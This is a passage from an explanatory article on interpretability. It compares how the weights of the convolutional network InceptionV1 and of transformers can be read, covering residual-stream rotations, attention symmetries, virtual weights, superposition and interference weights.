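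These results explain the spatial filtering in such a network unusually well. But if every layer uses the same eight kernels, the kernels can't explain the difference between an edge detector and a dog detector. A centre-surround kernel deep in the network subtracts a channel's surroundings from its centre, and the kernel looks the same whether the channel represents fur or wheels. The differences must lie mainly in the pointwise weights, which are also far more numerous. With 768 channels, a 7×7 depthwise layer has 37,632 weights and a pointwise layer of the same width has 589,824. Like the matrices of a transformer's MLP, pointwise weights can't be drawn as small images, and in ConvNeXt they also come in pairs of layers, the first increasing the number of channels and the second reducing it.

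### Polysemantic units and small weights

In 2020 Olah estimated that he and his collaborators on the Circuits project understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including some 80 per cent of those in the early layers. For the deeper layers, the share must therefore have been below 30 per cent.

Polysemantic units were a large part of the difficulty. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork separately, so it isn't responding to a subtle property that cats and cars share. A weight to or from such a unit has no single meaning. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected units have five meanings each, one set of weights represents 25 possible connections, which no one can examine separately.

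The weights between units can be misleading when taken at face value. For example, InceptionV1 has a unit that detects cars from wheels and windows and appears to do nothing else. The next layer has no corresponding unit. Instead, the car detector has strong weights to several units that mainly detect dogs, which would literally mean that a car is evidence for a dog. Olah and colleagues think that the network is storing the car feature across units that also detect other things, which they call superposition, and that later layers can recover it because cars and dogs seldom appear at the same place in an image.

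Researchers hoped that polysemantic units could be unfolded into pure features. Sparse autoencoders later partly did this for InceptionV1's early layers, and revealed curve features that studies of single units had missed.

Small weights are a separate problem. The Circuits papers usually interpret the largest connections and stop when the rest become too numerous, but the rest may still be important. Suppose a unit has three inputs with a weight of 1 and another 400 with weights of 0.02 or −0.02, and every input has an activation of 1. The large weights contribute 3. If the signs of the small weights are random, they typically contribute about 0.4 in either direction, and a reader can ignore them. If they are all positive, they contribute 8, so the size of the individual weights isn't enough to tell whether they can be ignored.

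*Visualizing Weights* leaves open how much the small weights matter, but takes polysemantic units as a hint that they could matter a lot. Training networks to have few nonzero weights would remove the long tail of small weights, but the 2021 paper considers it speculative whether findings about such networks would carry over to ordinary ones.

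## Why can a transformer's weight matrices not be read in the same way?

InceptionV1's architecture made the Circuits research much easier. The weights between two of its channels form a small grid that lines up with the image, most channels have their own ReLU, and a filter applies the same weights to every image. Most of a transformer's weight matrices lack at least one of these advantages. The reasons they are harder to read are independent of each other, and some also apply to convolutional networks.

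### No height or width

If the first MLP matrix in Vaswani and colleagues' base model were displayed as an image of 512 by 2,048 pixels, the placement of pixels next to each other would have no meaning, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons in that matrix, and making the same swap in the second matrix, leaves the output unchanged because the model applies the same nonlinearity to every neuron.

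The order of the channels in a convolutional layer is as arbitrary as the order of the rows and columns in a transformer's weight matrices. But convolutional weights also have height and width axes, whose order follows the layout of the image. The 5×5 grid of weights connecting two of InceptionV1's curve detectors shows an arc, which would be hard to spot in a list of 25 numbers. A 1×1 convolution also lacks such a grid, while a vision transformer's patch embedding has one.

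### Rotating the residual stream

Another problem is that the individual coordinates of the residual stream need not mean anything. Suppose the stream has two dimensions. One layer writes a message by adding (1, 0) to the stream, and a later layer reads it by taking the stream's dot product with (1, 0). The result is 1, so the first coordinate appears to carry the message.

Rotating all the vectors by 45° changes the writer and the reader from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A second reader, (0, 1), which received none of the message, becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and its dot product with the writer is still 0. Both readers receive exactly what they did before, but the message is now spread across both coordinates instead of being in the first alone.

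The same works for a stream of any width. Let *R* be a rotation and *Rᵀ* its inverse. If we replace every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding, by *R W*_out, and every matrix that reads from it by *W*_in *Rᵀ*, then

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^{T})(R\,W_{\text{out}})=W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$$

A rotation can change practically every entry of every weight matrix without changing the output. *ARO* (2026) points out that all layers must share the same rotation because they all add to the same stream. *GLF-Q* (2026) gives the corresponding rules for a vision transformer.

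A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture itself singles out. The residual stream has none, so a weight of 0.7 on its 200th coordinate depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. A ReLU does single out axes, because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because InceptionV1 applies ReLUs to its channels, researchers can reasonably try to label single channels.

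Normalisation somewhat limits the freedom to change the stream's axes. Many recent transformers use RMSNorm, which divides each stream vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it. Rotating the axes preserves that size, but stretching them would not. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which depends on the axes. For example, the subtraction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), but turns the rotated version, (0.71, 0.71), into (0, 0). *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) moves the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The converted network computes the same function and can be rotated freely.

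They proved this to compress language models. They rotated the stream so that its coordinates lined up with the main directions of variation, then deleted the least important coordinates. This removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on their test tasks.

### Axis alignment in trained models

The rotation argument shows that the architecture favours no axes, but *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that training does favour some. In a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would usually be spread over many coordinates.

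A more general test used kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. If a vector's features point in random directions, its coordinates should follow a bell curve and so have a kurtosis of about 3. In the trained model, the kurtosis was far higher, and replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not lower it. Rotating a trained model with this modified normalisation barely changed its loss (its average prediction error), so the model was not relying on its axes.

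The researchers then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the first, all the layers shared one rotation. The stream's kurtosis fell to 3, but extreme values still appeared along the axes that the layers used for their calculations. In the second, every connection to the stream had its own rotation, and the effect almost vanished. Both models learned as well as an ordinary one. The alignment therefore seems to be a side effect of training that requires many layers to share the same axes.

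The researchers suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent, by contrast, produces the same model whether or not the network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, as *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) tested this suspicion on GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also scales steps weight by weight, and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. This is strong evidence that the training algorithm is responsible.

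The extreme coordinates may still be useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes that they control the size of the other coordinates, since one huge entry makes RMSNorm shrink the rest. When the researchers gave a 24.6-billion-parameter model a learned scaling step that could serve the same purpose, its largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. This explanation is compatible with the one based on Adam, because RMSNorm would respond in the same way to a huge value in any direction, and Adam could explain why the value ends up on an axis.

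None of this makes the matrices much easier to read. More than 95 per cent of the coordinates in the 200-million-parameter model had no extreme values, and a coordinate that works as a volume control carries little information about the content of the text.

### Queries and keys

We can also change an attention head's query and key matrices without affecting its output. Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so a change to one can be undone in the other. For example, the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3) have the dot product 2 + 3 = 5. If we multiply the first entry of every query by 10 and divide the first entry of every key by 10, the vectors become (20, 1) and (0.1, 3), and their dot product is still 5. From the query matrix alone, the first entry would now seem far more important than the second.

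In general, any invertible matrix *M* can be applied to the keys if its inverse is applied to the queries. Leaving out the division by √*d*, the score between positions *i* and *j* is

$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)^{T}(W_Kx_j)=x_i^{T}\,\bigl(W_Q^{T}W_K\bigr)\,x_j$$

and *M* cancels in the product *W_QᵀW_K*. For a head with queries of 64 entries, *M* has 4,096 entries, which are free apart from the requirement that it be invertible. The value and output matrices have the same freedom, because only their product, *W_O W_V*, matters.

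Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, review a proof that, apart from reordering the heads and some rare exceptions, these are the only changes to an attention layer's weights that leave its function intact. Adding position vectors to the stream, as the original transformer did, makes no difference to this. Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, does. It divides each query and key into pairs of entries and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that the score depends on the distance between tokens:

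$$s_{ij}=x_i^{T}\,W_Q^{T}\,R(i-j)\,W_K\,x_j$$

Now *M* cancels only if it commutes with the rotation *R*. That leaves one angle and one scale for each pair, or 64 free numbers for a 64-entry head instead of 4,096. The value and output matrices still have all 4,096. *W_QᵀW_K* also no longer fully describes where the head attends. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) replaces it with a family of products, one for each relative position.

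Some properties of these products do not depend on any choice of axes. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much the product changes with distance:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta\in D}\frac{\|W_Q^{T}(R(\Delta)-I)W_K\|^{2}}{\|W_Q^{T}W_K\|^{2}}$$

*D* is a list of distances that double from 1 up to the longest text the model accepts, and *I* is the identity matrix. If ρ is zero, none of these distances affects the head's scores. Bento compared ρ with how strongly each head behaved as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, so stronger induction heads tended to have lower ρ, as one might expect of heads that match content.

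This is a real but limited result from weights alone. In the largest model, the smallest band of low-ρ heads that included the ten strongest induction heads covered 30 per cent of all heads, so ρ can narrow the search for induction heads but can't complete it. Bento also had to run the models on repeated random sequences to establish which heads were induction heads.

### Mixing that depends on the input

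In a convolutional layer, the weight for the upper left of the window always applies to whatever is at the upper left. An attention head works out afresh for every input which positions to combine. Leaving out biases, a convolution with offsets *v* and an attention layer with heads *h* compute

$$y_i=\sum_{v}W_v\,x_{i+v}\qquad\text{and}\qquad y_i=\sum_{h}\sum_{j}A^{h}_{ij}(x)\,W^{h}_{O}W^{h}_{V}\,x_j$$

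Here *A*ʰ is the head's attention pattern, which depends on the whole input *x*. The weights fix what a head does to the information it moves, but they don't fix where the information comes from. (A ReLU also makes a convolutional unit's output depend on the input in a nonlinear way, but only after the unit has added up its inputs with fixed weights.)

A head computes its scores with fixed weights, but reading those weights is not enough to know its attention pattern. The shares in the pattern must add up to 1, so each share depends on every other token. In the earlier example, scores of 2 and 0 gave shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third token with a score of 5 reduces the first token's share to about 0.05, even though the weights and the first token's score stay the same.

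Some attention heads behave roughly like convolutions. If every head always attended to one fixed offset, the two formulas would be the same, and Elhage and colleagues cite evidence that vision models often have heads of roughly this kind. Their one-layer language models also had a few, such as one that attends to the current token or the one before it. For other heads, researchers can run the model, record the attention patterns and hold them fixed. An attention-only transformer then becomes a linear function of its tokens (leaving normalisation aside), which is much easier to analyse, but the analysis holds only for texts that produce those patterns.

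### Connections between distant layers

Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, any layer can act directly on any later one. The strength of that direct connection doesn't appear in either layer's matrices. It is their product:

$$V=W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\,W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}$$

Elhage and colleagues call the entries of *V* virtual weights. In the two-dimensional example, the value of 1 that the rotation left unchanged was a virtual weight. Rotations always cancel in these products, so virtual weights don't depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates. This makes them much better candidates for reading than the matrices themselves.

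Virtual weights resemble the expanded weights from the work on InceptionV1, except that the matrix product doesn't have to ignore any ReLUs, because a direct path through the residual stream has none. The only complication is normalisation, which multiplies everything a layer reads by a factor that changes with the input. So virtual weights into the same layer can be compared with each other, but comparisons between different layers are less reliable.

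Two MLP layers with 2,048 neurons each have about 4.2 million virtual weights between them. A stack of six such layers has 15 pairs of layers, and so about 63 million virtual weights, but only 12.6 million actual ones. Some of the virtual weights may be interference between features that share dimensions. These counts also leave out the routes that pass through attention heads. If the attention layer between two neighbouring MLPs has eight heads, each pair of neurons has one direct weight plus one for each head. That makes nine numbers, as many as in one slice of a 3×3 filter, but they correspond to heads instead of positions.

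ResNets, the convolutional networks that popularised residual connections, also have long-range connections, because they add each block's output to a running sum. According to Elhage and colleagues, they differ from transformers in applying nonlinearities to that sum or wherever a layer reads from it. A ResNet's channels therefore keep a privileged basis, but multiplying its layers' weights together only approximates the long-range connections, which makes a ResNet harder to analyse than a transformer in this respect.

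### MLP neurons do have a privileged basis

Inside an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each of the 2,048 hidden neurons separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation there, unlike a rotation of a head's values. The neurons can be reordered but not blended. A researcher could in principle label them and read the virtual weights between them, much as Circuits did with channels.

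Elhage and colleagues saw several reasons to hope that MLP neurons would be interpretable. The nonlinearity should encourage features to line up with neurons, and an MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so there is less need for features to share neurons. In practice, they found the neurons very hard to interpret. The main exception was a group of neurons about 5 per cent of the way through the network, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Others later found that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. Polysemanticity also limited the reading of InceptionV1's deeper layers, and the residual stream's lack of a privileged basis doesn't explain it. The problem matters a great deal because MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

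Some facts about a neuron can be found without a label. For example, rotating the residual stream does not change the dot product of a neuron's input and output vectors. For some neurons this product is strongly negative, so they may be erasing information from the stream by responding to a direction and then writing its opposite.

### Tables of tokens

A product of matrices is easiest to read when its inputs and outputs both have a known meaning, as tokens do in a language model. The embedding matrix *W_E* turns each token into a vector in the residual stream, and the unembedding matrix *W_U* turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. A transformer with no layers is just *W_U W_E*, a table of how strongly each token predicts each possible next token.

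Elhage and colleagues extended this to models with one attention layer and no MLPs. Each head there has two tables:

$$W_E^{T}\,W_Q^{T}W_K\,W_E\qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\,W_OW_V\,W_E$$

The query–key table contains a score for how much each token attends to every other token. The output–value table shows how attending to a token changes the prediction. All the arbitrary choices of axes cancel out. Together the tables yield patterns of three tokens, called skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the score of "mind" as the next token.

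Most heads devoted much of their capacity to copying, which means that a token raises the probability that it will occur again in places where it would plausibly fit. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads by a summary measure based on eigenvalues. The tables also revealed mistakes. If one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because one table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the other links it to "mind" and "bay", and nothing links all three words. The researchers often found errors of this type in the weights.

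With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where each entry makes sense but nobody can keep them all in mind.

Even that may be too generous, because the tables leave out how tokens compete for attention. Suppose the token after Q should be T if the text began AC or BD, and F if it began AD or BC. No single earlier token helps to predict the answer, so a list of skip-trigrams doesn't help either. But two attention heads can solve the problem. If B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. If the text began with A instead, the head attends to C or D and writes the right answer. The second head does the same with A and B exchanged. A reader who took each table entry as a separate rule would misunderstand both heads. How much this matters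 in trained models can't be determined from the weights, because it depends on which tokens tend to occur together.

In two-layer models, the products connect one head to another, which is how Elhage and colleagues explained induction heads. A head in the first layer stores at each position which token came before it. A second-layer head uses that record in its keys to find positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token. The product of the matrices along this route mostly matches tokens with themselves, as the explanation requires. A software bug affected their diagram of which heads work together. The corrected version kept this connection but showed more interaction between heads than first reported.

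Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) suggests why tokens worked so well as labels in these models. Token embeddings are close to the simple features of very early layers, and unembedding vectors are close to the features in very late layers that make the model output a particular token. A small model has little in between, but the middle layers of a large model represent many things that don't correspond to any single token.

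### Vocabulary and class projections

Researchers can still compare the weights of deeper layers with the vocabulary. Each MLP neuron has an output vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Dar, Geva and collaborators extended this method to all of a transformer's weight matrices, and Loftus and colleagues describe two of their tests. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews, and the changes in its weights projected onto words that express opinions about films. In the other, they compared two separately trained copies of BERT, an earlier language model. The weights of corresponding layers matched when projected onto the vocabulary, although the raw weights seemed unrelated. The rotation argument implies this result, because nothing in training forces two models to use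 the same axes.

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) adapted the method to seven image classifiers. They compared the vectors in each classifier's last matrix, one per class, with the vectors that the MLP and attention layers can add to the residual stream, and recorded the best match for each class in each layer.

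In the deeper blocks, the matches were significantly better than in a network with random weights. The best MLP layers also scored higher than the best attention layers. Some vectors were easy to interpret. One in the eleventh MLP layer of a 12-block model promoted rackets, tennis balls, ping-pong balls, volleyballs and croquet balls, and another promoted rifles, revolvers and holsters. Others were less coherent, such as one that promoted guinea pigs, beavers, hares, hamsters and catamarans. These are selected examples, so they don't show how many vectors are this clear.

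One of the seven networks did not follow the pattern. It averages all its image tokens before classifying, whereas most of the others use a special class token. The researchers suggest that it may spread each class over many vectors, in which case the method would miss information that is present. A projection also shows only directions that affect the class scores. One of the networks distinguishes 100 classes in a stream of 768 dimensions, so the projection cannot show at least 668 dimensions.

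The projection does not interpret the neurons' input weights. In a language model, the stream begins and ends with tokens, so the same vocabulary can describe both what a neuron detects and what it writes, but a vision transformer's stream begins with patches and ends with classes. Vilas and colleagues left the input weights for future work. To check that the output vectors mattered in practice, they ran the networks on images and looked at the five most active neurons for each token. In the second-to-last MLP layers, these neurons promoted the correct class more often when the network classified the image correctly than when it made a mistake, again except in the network that averages its tokens.

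## Why do large weights mislead when features share dimensions?

A large virtual weight can connect two unrelated features, even though virtual weights don't depend on the residual stream's arbitrary axes. This happens when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then have to overlap, and the overlaps create connections that serve no purpose.

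Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units, but the two are not the same. If a layer has two units and two features, the units may be polysemantic only because the features' directions lie at an angle to the axes, and a rotation would separate them. With three features and two units, no rotation can give each feature its own unit. Superposition can also occur where no axis has a special meaning, as in the residual stream.

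### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores three features in a two-dimensional vector, using directions of length 1 that are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit takes the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, with a strength of 1, its own reader gets 1 and the other two readers get −0.5 each. The full table of features and readers is

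$$W^{T}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where the columns of *W* are the three directions. Without superposition, every entry off the diagonal could be zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes these entries as the distortion that comes with the extra capacity.

A ReLU after each reader turns −0.5 into 0, so a single active feature is recovered exactly. If the first two features are active, their readers each get 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reader gets 0.

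Whether the triangle works better than giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is independently present, at strength 1, in 1 per cent of inputs. Dropping the third feature produces an average squared error of 0.01, while the triangle produces about 0.00015, because it makes errors only when features coincide. If each feature were present in half of inputs, the triangle would do slightly worse than dropping one (0.56 against 0.5).

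Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features *x* into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it as ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*). When one feature at a time is active, with strength 1, the error adds up to

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\text{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2+b_i)\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_j)^2$$

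Here *wᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *Iᵢ* is its importance and *bᵢ* is the bias of the unit that reads it. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the loss from interference between them. With zero bias, negative overlaps add no loss, and a negative bias can also cancel small positive ones. Without the ReLU, negative overlaps add as much loss as positive ones, and storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss.

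In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such neat shapes are partly specific to toy models, but the reasons for sharing dimensions seem to apply more widely. Many features are usually absent, since most positions in an image contain no dog head and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King. A space with many dimensions also has a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other, so each overlap can be small.

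Which features share a dimension depends on how they occur together. In the toy models, features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, while features that always occurred together were at right angles when there were enough dimensions. InceptionV1's mixing of cars with dogs fits this pattern.

### Accidental connections

Now suppose that a later layer has two outputs. Output A should respond to the first feature with a weight of 1, and output B to the second feature with a weight of 4. If each output reads the direction of its own feature, the virtual weights are:

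| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output B | −2 | 4 | −2 |

The −2 in the first column is only a side effect of the strong connection from feature 2 to output B, but a reader going by size would conclude that feature 1 mainly suppresses B. If the two features never occur together and B has a ReLU, the −2 has no effect. Making B's input direction perpendicular to feature 1 would remove the −2, but B's weight from feature 3 would then be −4. In two dimensions, no choice of direction makes both unwanted weights zero.

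A note on weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2023 treats the general case. Let *W*\* contain the weights that the network would ideally have between the features of two layers, and let *xᵢ* and *yⱼ* be the directions of those features. The note's formula implies that the virtual weight from feature *i* to feature *j* is roughly

$$V_{ji}=\sum_{k,l}\,(y_j\cdot y_k)\;W^{*}_{kl}\;(x_l\cdot x_i)$$

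If all the feature directions were at right angles to each other and had length 1, each virtual weight would contain only the intended weight. Otherwise it also includes small contributions from many other weights, so a strong connection between one pair of features can add weight between pairs that should have no connection.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these leaks interference weights. They also point out that weights may not add up as the formula assumes. For example, a single weight of 2 can double two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, whereas the formula would give a weight of 4.

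Large weights can mislead because some interference weights may be as large as useful ones. Looking only at the largest weights is a reasonable way to ignore interference in Olah and colleagues' simplest toy model, which stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and has to reproduce each one. In two separately trained copies, the useful weights were clearly positive, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. But in a second model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated task, useful and interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues had seen signs of the same overlap in a real language model. They present all this as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in it.

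### A transformer with every connection written out

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a trained transformer. They define these as connections between interpretable components that are either irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their model has one layer, four attention heads, an MLP with 1,024 neurons and a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. They trained it on English text and code, and left out normalisation so that every path would be a fixed product of matrices.

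Tokens and positions have known meanings, and so do the model's outputs, called logits, which are its scores for each possible next token. The MLP neurons were likely to be polysemantic. The researchers therefore replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse model trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, and added its remaining error back in so that the outputs matched the original's. They could then write out a separate virtual weight for every pair of endpoints:

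| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Token or position to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| Feature to logit | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to logit, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through an attention head | 83.9 million |
| Query to key, in an attention head | 104.9 million |

The vocabulary's 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions make 5,120 possible inputs, and the transcoder has 4,096 features. Multiplying these out, with a separate table for each head where needed, turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. All of them pass through the same 256 dimensions, so they can't vary independently.

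### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two things about these weights. The first, effectiveness, estimates how much the model's predictions would change without a given weight:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}_p(a)\bigr]$$

Here *a* lists the weight's contribution to each logit, *p* contains the model's probabilities for the next token, and 𝔼 is the average over the text. The variance is computed using those probabilities, so a weight that raised every logit equally would score zero. This is correct because the softmax cancels a uniform shift. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

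For a weight that acts on a single logit *j*, the formula becomes

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr]$$

where *s* is the activation of the weight's source. Suppose a weight of 2 promotes a token that has a probability of 0.0001 whenever the source is active, and a weight of 0.5 from the same source promotes a token with a probability of 0.4. With *s* = 1, the two weights score 0.0002 and 0.03. The second is a quarter of the size but 150 times as effective.

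Effectiveness doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The second measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. For a weight acting on one logit,

$$\text{helpfulness}(w)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\bigr)+s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\bigr]$$

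where the last symbol is 1 if token *j* is the correct token *t* and 0 otherwise. In the example with a weight of 0.5 and a probability of 0.4, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.33 when the token is correct and lowers it by 0.17 when it isn't. The weight is therefore helpful overall if the token is correct more than about 34 per cent of the time.

Most weights help in some places and hurt in others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. The effectiveness estimates covered every weight and used about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes a lot of computation to measure for weights that don't connect directly to a logit, so the whole-model estimates used random samples of weights, each measured over a billion tokens.

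### "IN" and "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting a final "E" after the token "IN", even though none of its three main paths ranks "E" first. The direct path gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, and its total is the highest.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The second term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero and the first is negative, so removing this weight can only lower the training loss. If training had adjusted each virtual weight separately, there would have been no reason for this one to become large.

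The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths keep the probability of "utions" close to zero. Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible capital-letter continuations.

Large weights don't always mislead. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights, which promote the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, are also very helpful. But for a feature that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, the largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list but leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

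Large weights can also mislead when effects through other paths offset them. Another feature responds to newlines in repeated blocks of declarations in code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions, but positions also affect the feature through the attention heads, and the two effects add up to a roughly constant amount. The feature therefore depends less on how far into the text a token is than the direct weights suggest. The negative weights from other whitespace tokens are more informative. Attention pushes the feature up by similar amounts on newlines and on other whitespace, and these negative weights stop it from responding to the other whitespace.

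Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude, but effectiveness separates them better. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each of the six groups of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense, since training is most likely to correct harmful weights that strongly affect predictions.

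### How many weights can be removed?

If most virtual weights were interference, deleting them might leave a network small enough to interpret. The researchers deleted weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. The whole model has a loss of 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for random guessing. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more.

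But even 15 per cent of 331 million is about 50 million weights. When the researchers cut the model to 1 per cent, roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer, it performed much worse.

A better ranking probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness, and the share was still in the tens of per cent when the researchers counted only statistically clear cases. Many of these weights help very little, but keeping even 90 per cent of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.43 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times the original number of parameters. Keeping 99 per cent would take 13.6 per cent, or 45 million. These estimates treat each weight on its own, and removing many at once could have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their individual effects.

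Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a compact description. For example, if 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one, a rule that the second group follows the first takes a million weights between tokens, but would take only one weight if each group had its own feature. Their suspicion is plausible, but nobody has yet found units that make this model sparse, and some of what it has learned, such as which particular tokens follow each other, may not have a short description.

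### Larger models and convolutional networks

The "utions" weight is good evidence that training can leave large, useless connections in a real transformer. Both of its ends are tokens, so a poor choice of features can't explain it. But superposition may not be the only cause of the harmful weights, because the model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and longer training might have removed some of them.

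The percentages are less likely to carry over to large models. A one-layer model lacks the connections between features in different MLP layers that make up most of the virtual weights in a deep network. Large models also have normalisation, wider residual streams and many more features. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, found many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Interference would produce this pattern, but that work didn't measure whether the weights were harmful.

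The measurements are also hard to repeat at that scale. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible pairs, and Olah and colleagues worry that a full description of a large model may need billions of features. Researchers therefore need substitutes for helpfulness that take less computation, or methods that explain one input at a time and so leave out connections that input doesn't use.

Interference weights affect a network's outputs on some inputs, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. A description that leaves them out may capture what the network has learned but miss some of its mistakes. Olah and colleagues think research on whether a model's aims are safe can probably ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced.

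Large weights can mislead in convolutional networks as well as transformers. Superposition requires only that features be rare and outnumber the available dimensions, and the car detector in *Zoom In* is one convolutional example. A privileged basis doesn't prevent superposition, because there can still be more features than channels. The two kinds of network seem to differ in degree, since units with a single meaning are common in InceptionV1's early layers but rare in language models. These networks also learn from different data, so the architecture may not be the main reason for the difference. Some of the expanded weights that the Circuits researchers calculated through InceptionV1's narrow layers may also be interference, because those layers are a bottleneck.

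## What do pictures of a unit's preferred input show in each architecture?

Past the first layer, researchers label units by their activations. The simplest standard method is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate a unit most. The other, feature visualisation, builds an image from scratch to activate the unit. Both should work on any network that takes images, so researchers can use them to compare convolutional networks with transformers without reading weights.

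### Photographs and optimised images

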